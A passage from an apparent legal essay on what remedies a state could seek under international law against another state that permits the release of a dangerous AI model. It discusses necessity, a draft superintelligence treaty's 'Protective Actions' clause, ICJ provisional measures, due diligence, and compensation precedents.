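State C could not rely on *necessity* instead. This defence can excuse a breach that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, but not a violation of the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on aggression.

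Article XII of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow "Protective Actions" against states that pursue superintelligence. Such actions could include narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort, subject to review, according to the notes to the article. The UN Charter prevails over other treaties, so the parties could not give one another a right to bomb a country that had never joined. It is doubtful whether a state that did join could validly consent in advance to being attacked. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States or China could veto it.

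### What State C could obtain

Suppose State C learns before the release that the developer's own tests show the model can help shut down hospitals, and that State A has no power to stop the release. If both states accept the International Court's jurisdiction, State C can ask for *provisional measures*, binding interim orders that the Court can issue within weeks. It would have to show that the rights it claims are plausible and that irreparable harm is imminent. Patients' deaths would be irreparable harm, but the judges might consider an attack by an unknown user too speculative. State C should also complain that State A never assessed the risk, because that failure can be a breach even if no harm occurs. At best, the Court would order State A to take precautions, perhaps including delaying the release.

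If State A has not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, State C can ask for information, protest, close its market and start gathering votes to request an advisory opinion. The developer will almost certainly have released the model before the Court gives its opinion.

After the attack, a court with jurisdiction could declare that State A failed to exercise due diligence and order it to put effective rules in place. Compensation would still require proof that this failure caused the harm. If no court had jurisdiction, the injured state would have to negotiate with State A. In 1955 the United States paid Japan 2 million dollars for injuries and damage from its nuclear tests in the Pacific, including to the crew of a fishing boat, but expressly avoided the question of legal liability. State A might make a similar payment and still pass no law. The patients' families could also sue the developer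 for negligence in State A's courts, without needing State A's consent or a ruling on international law.
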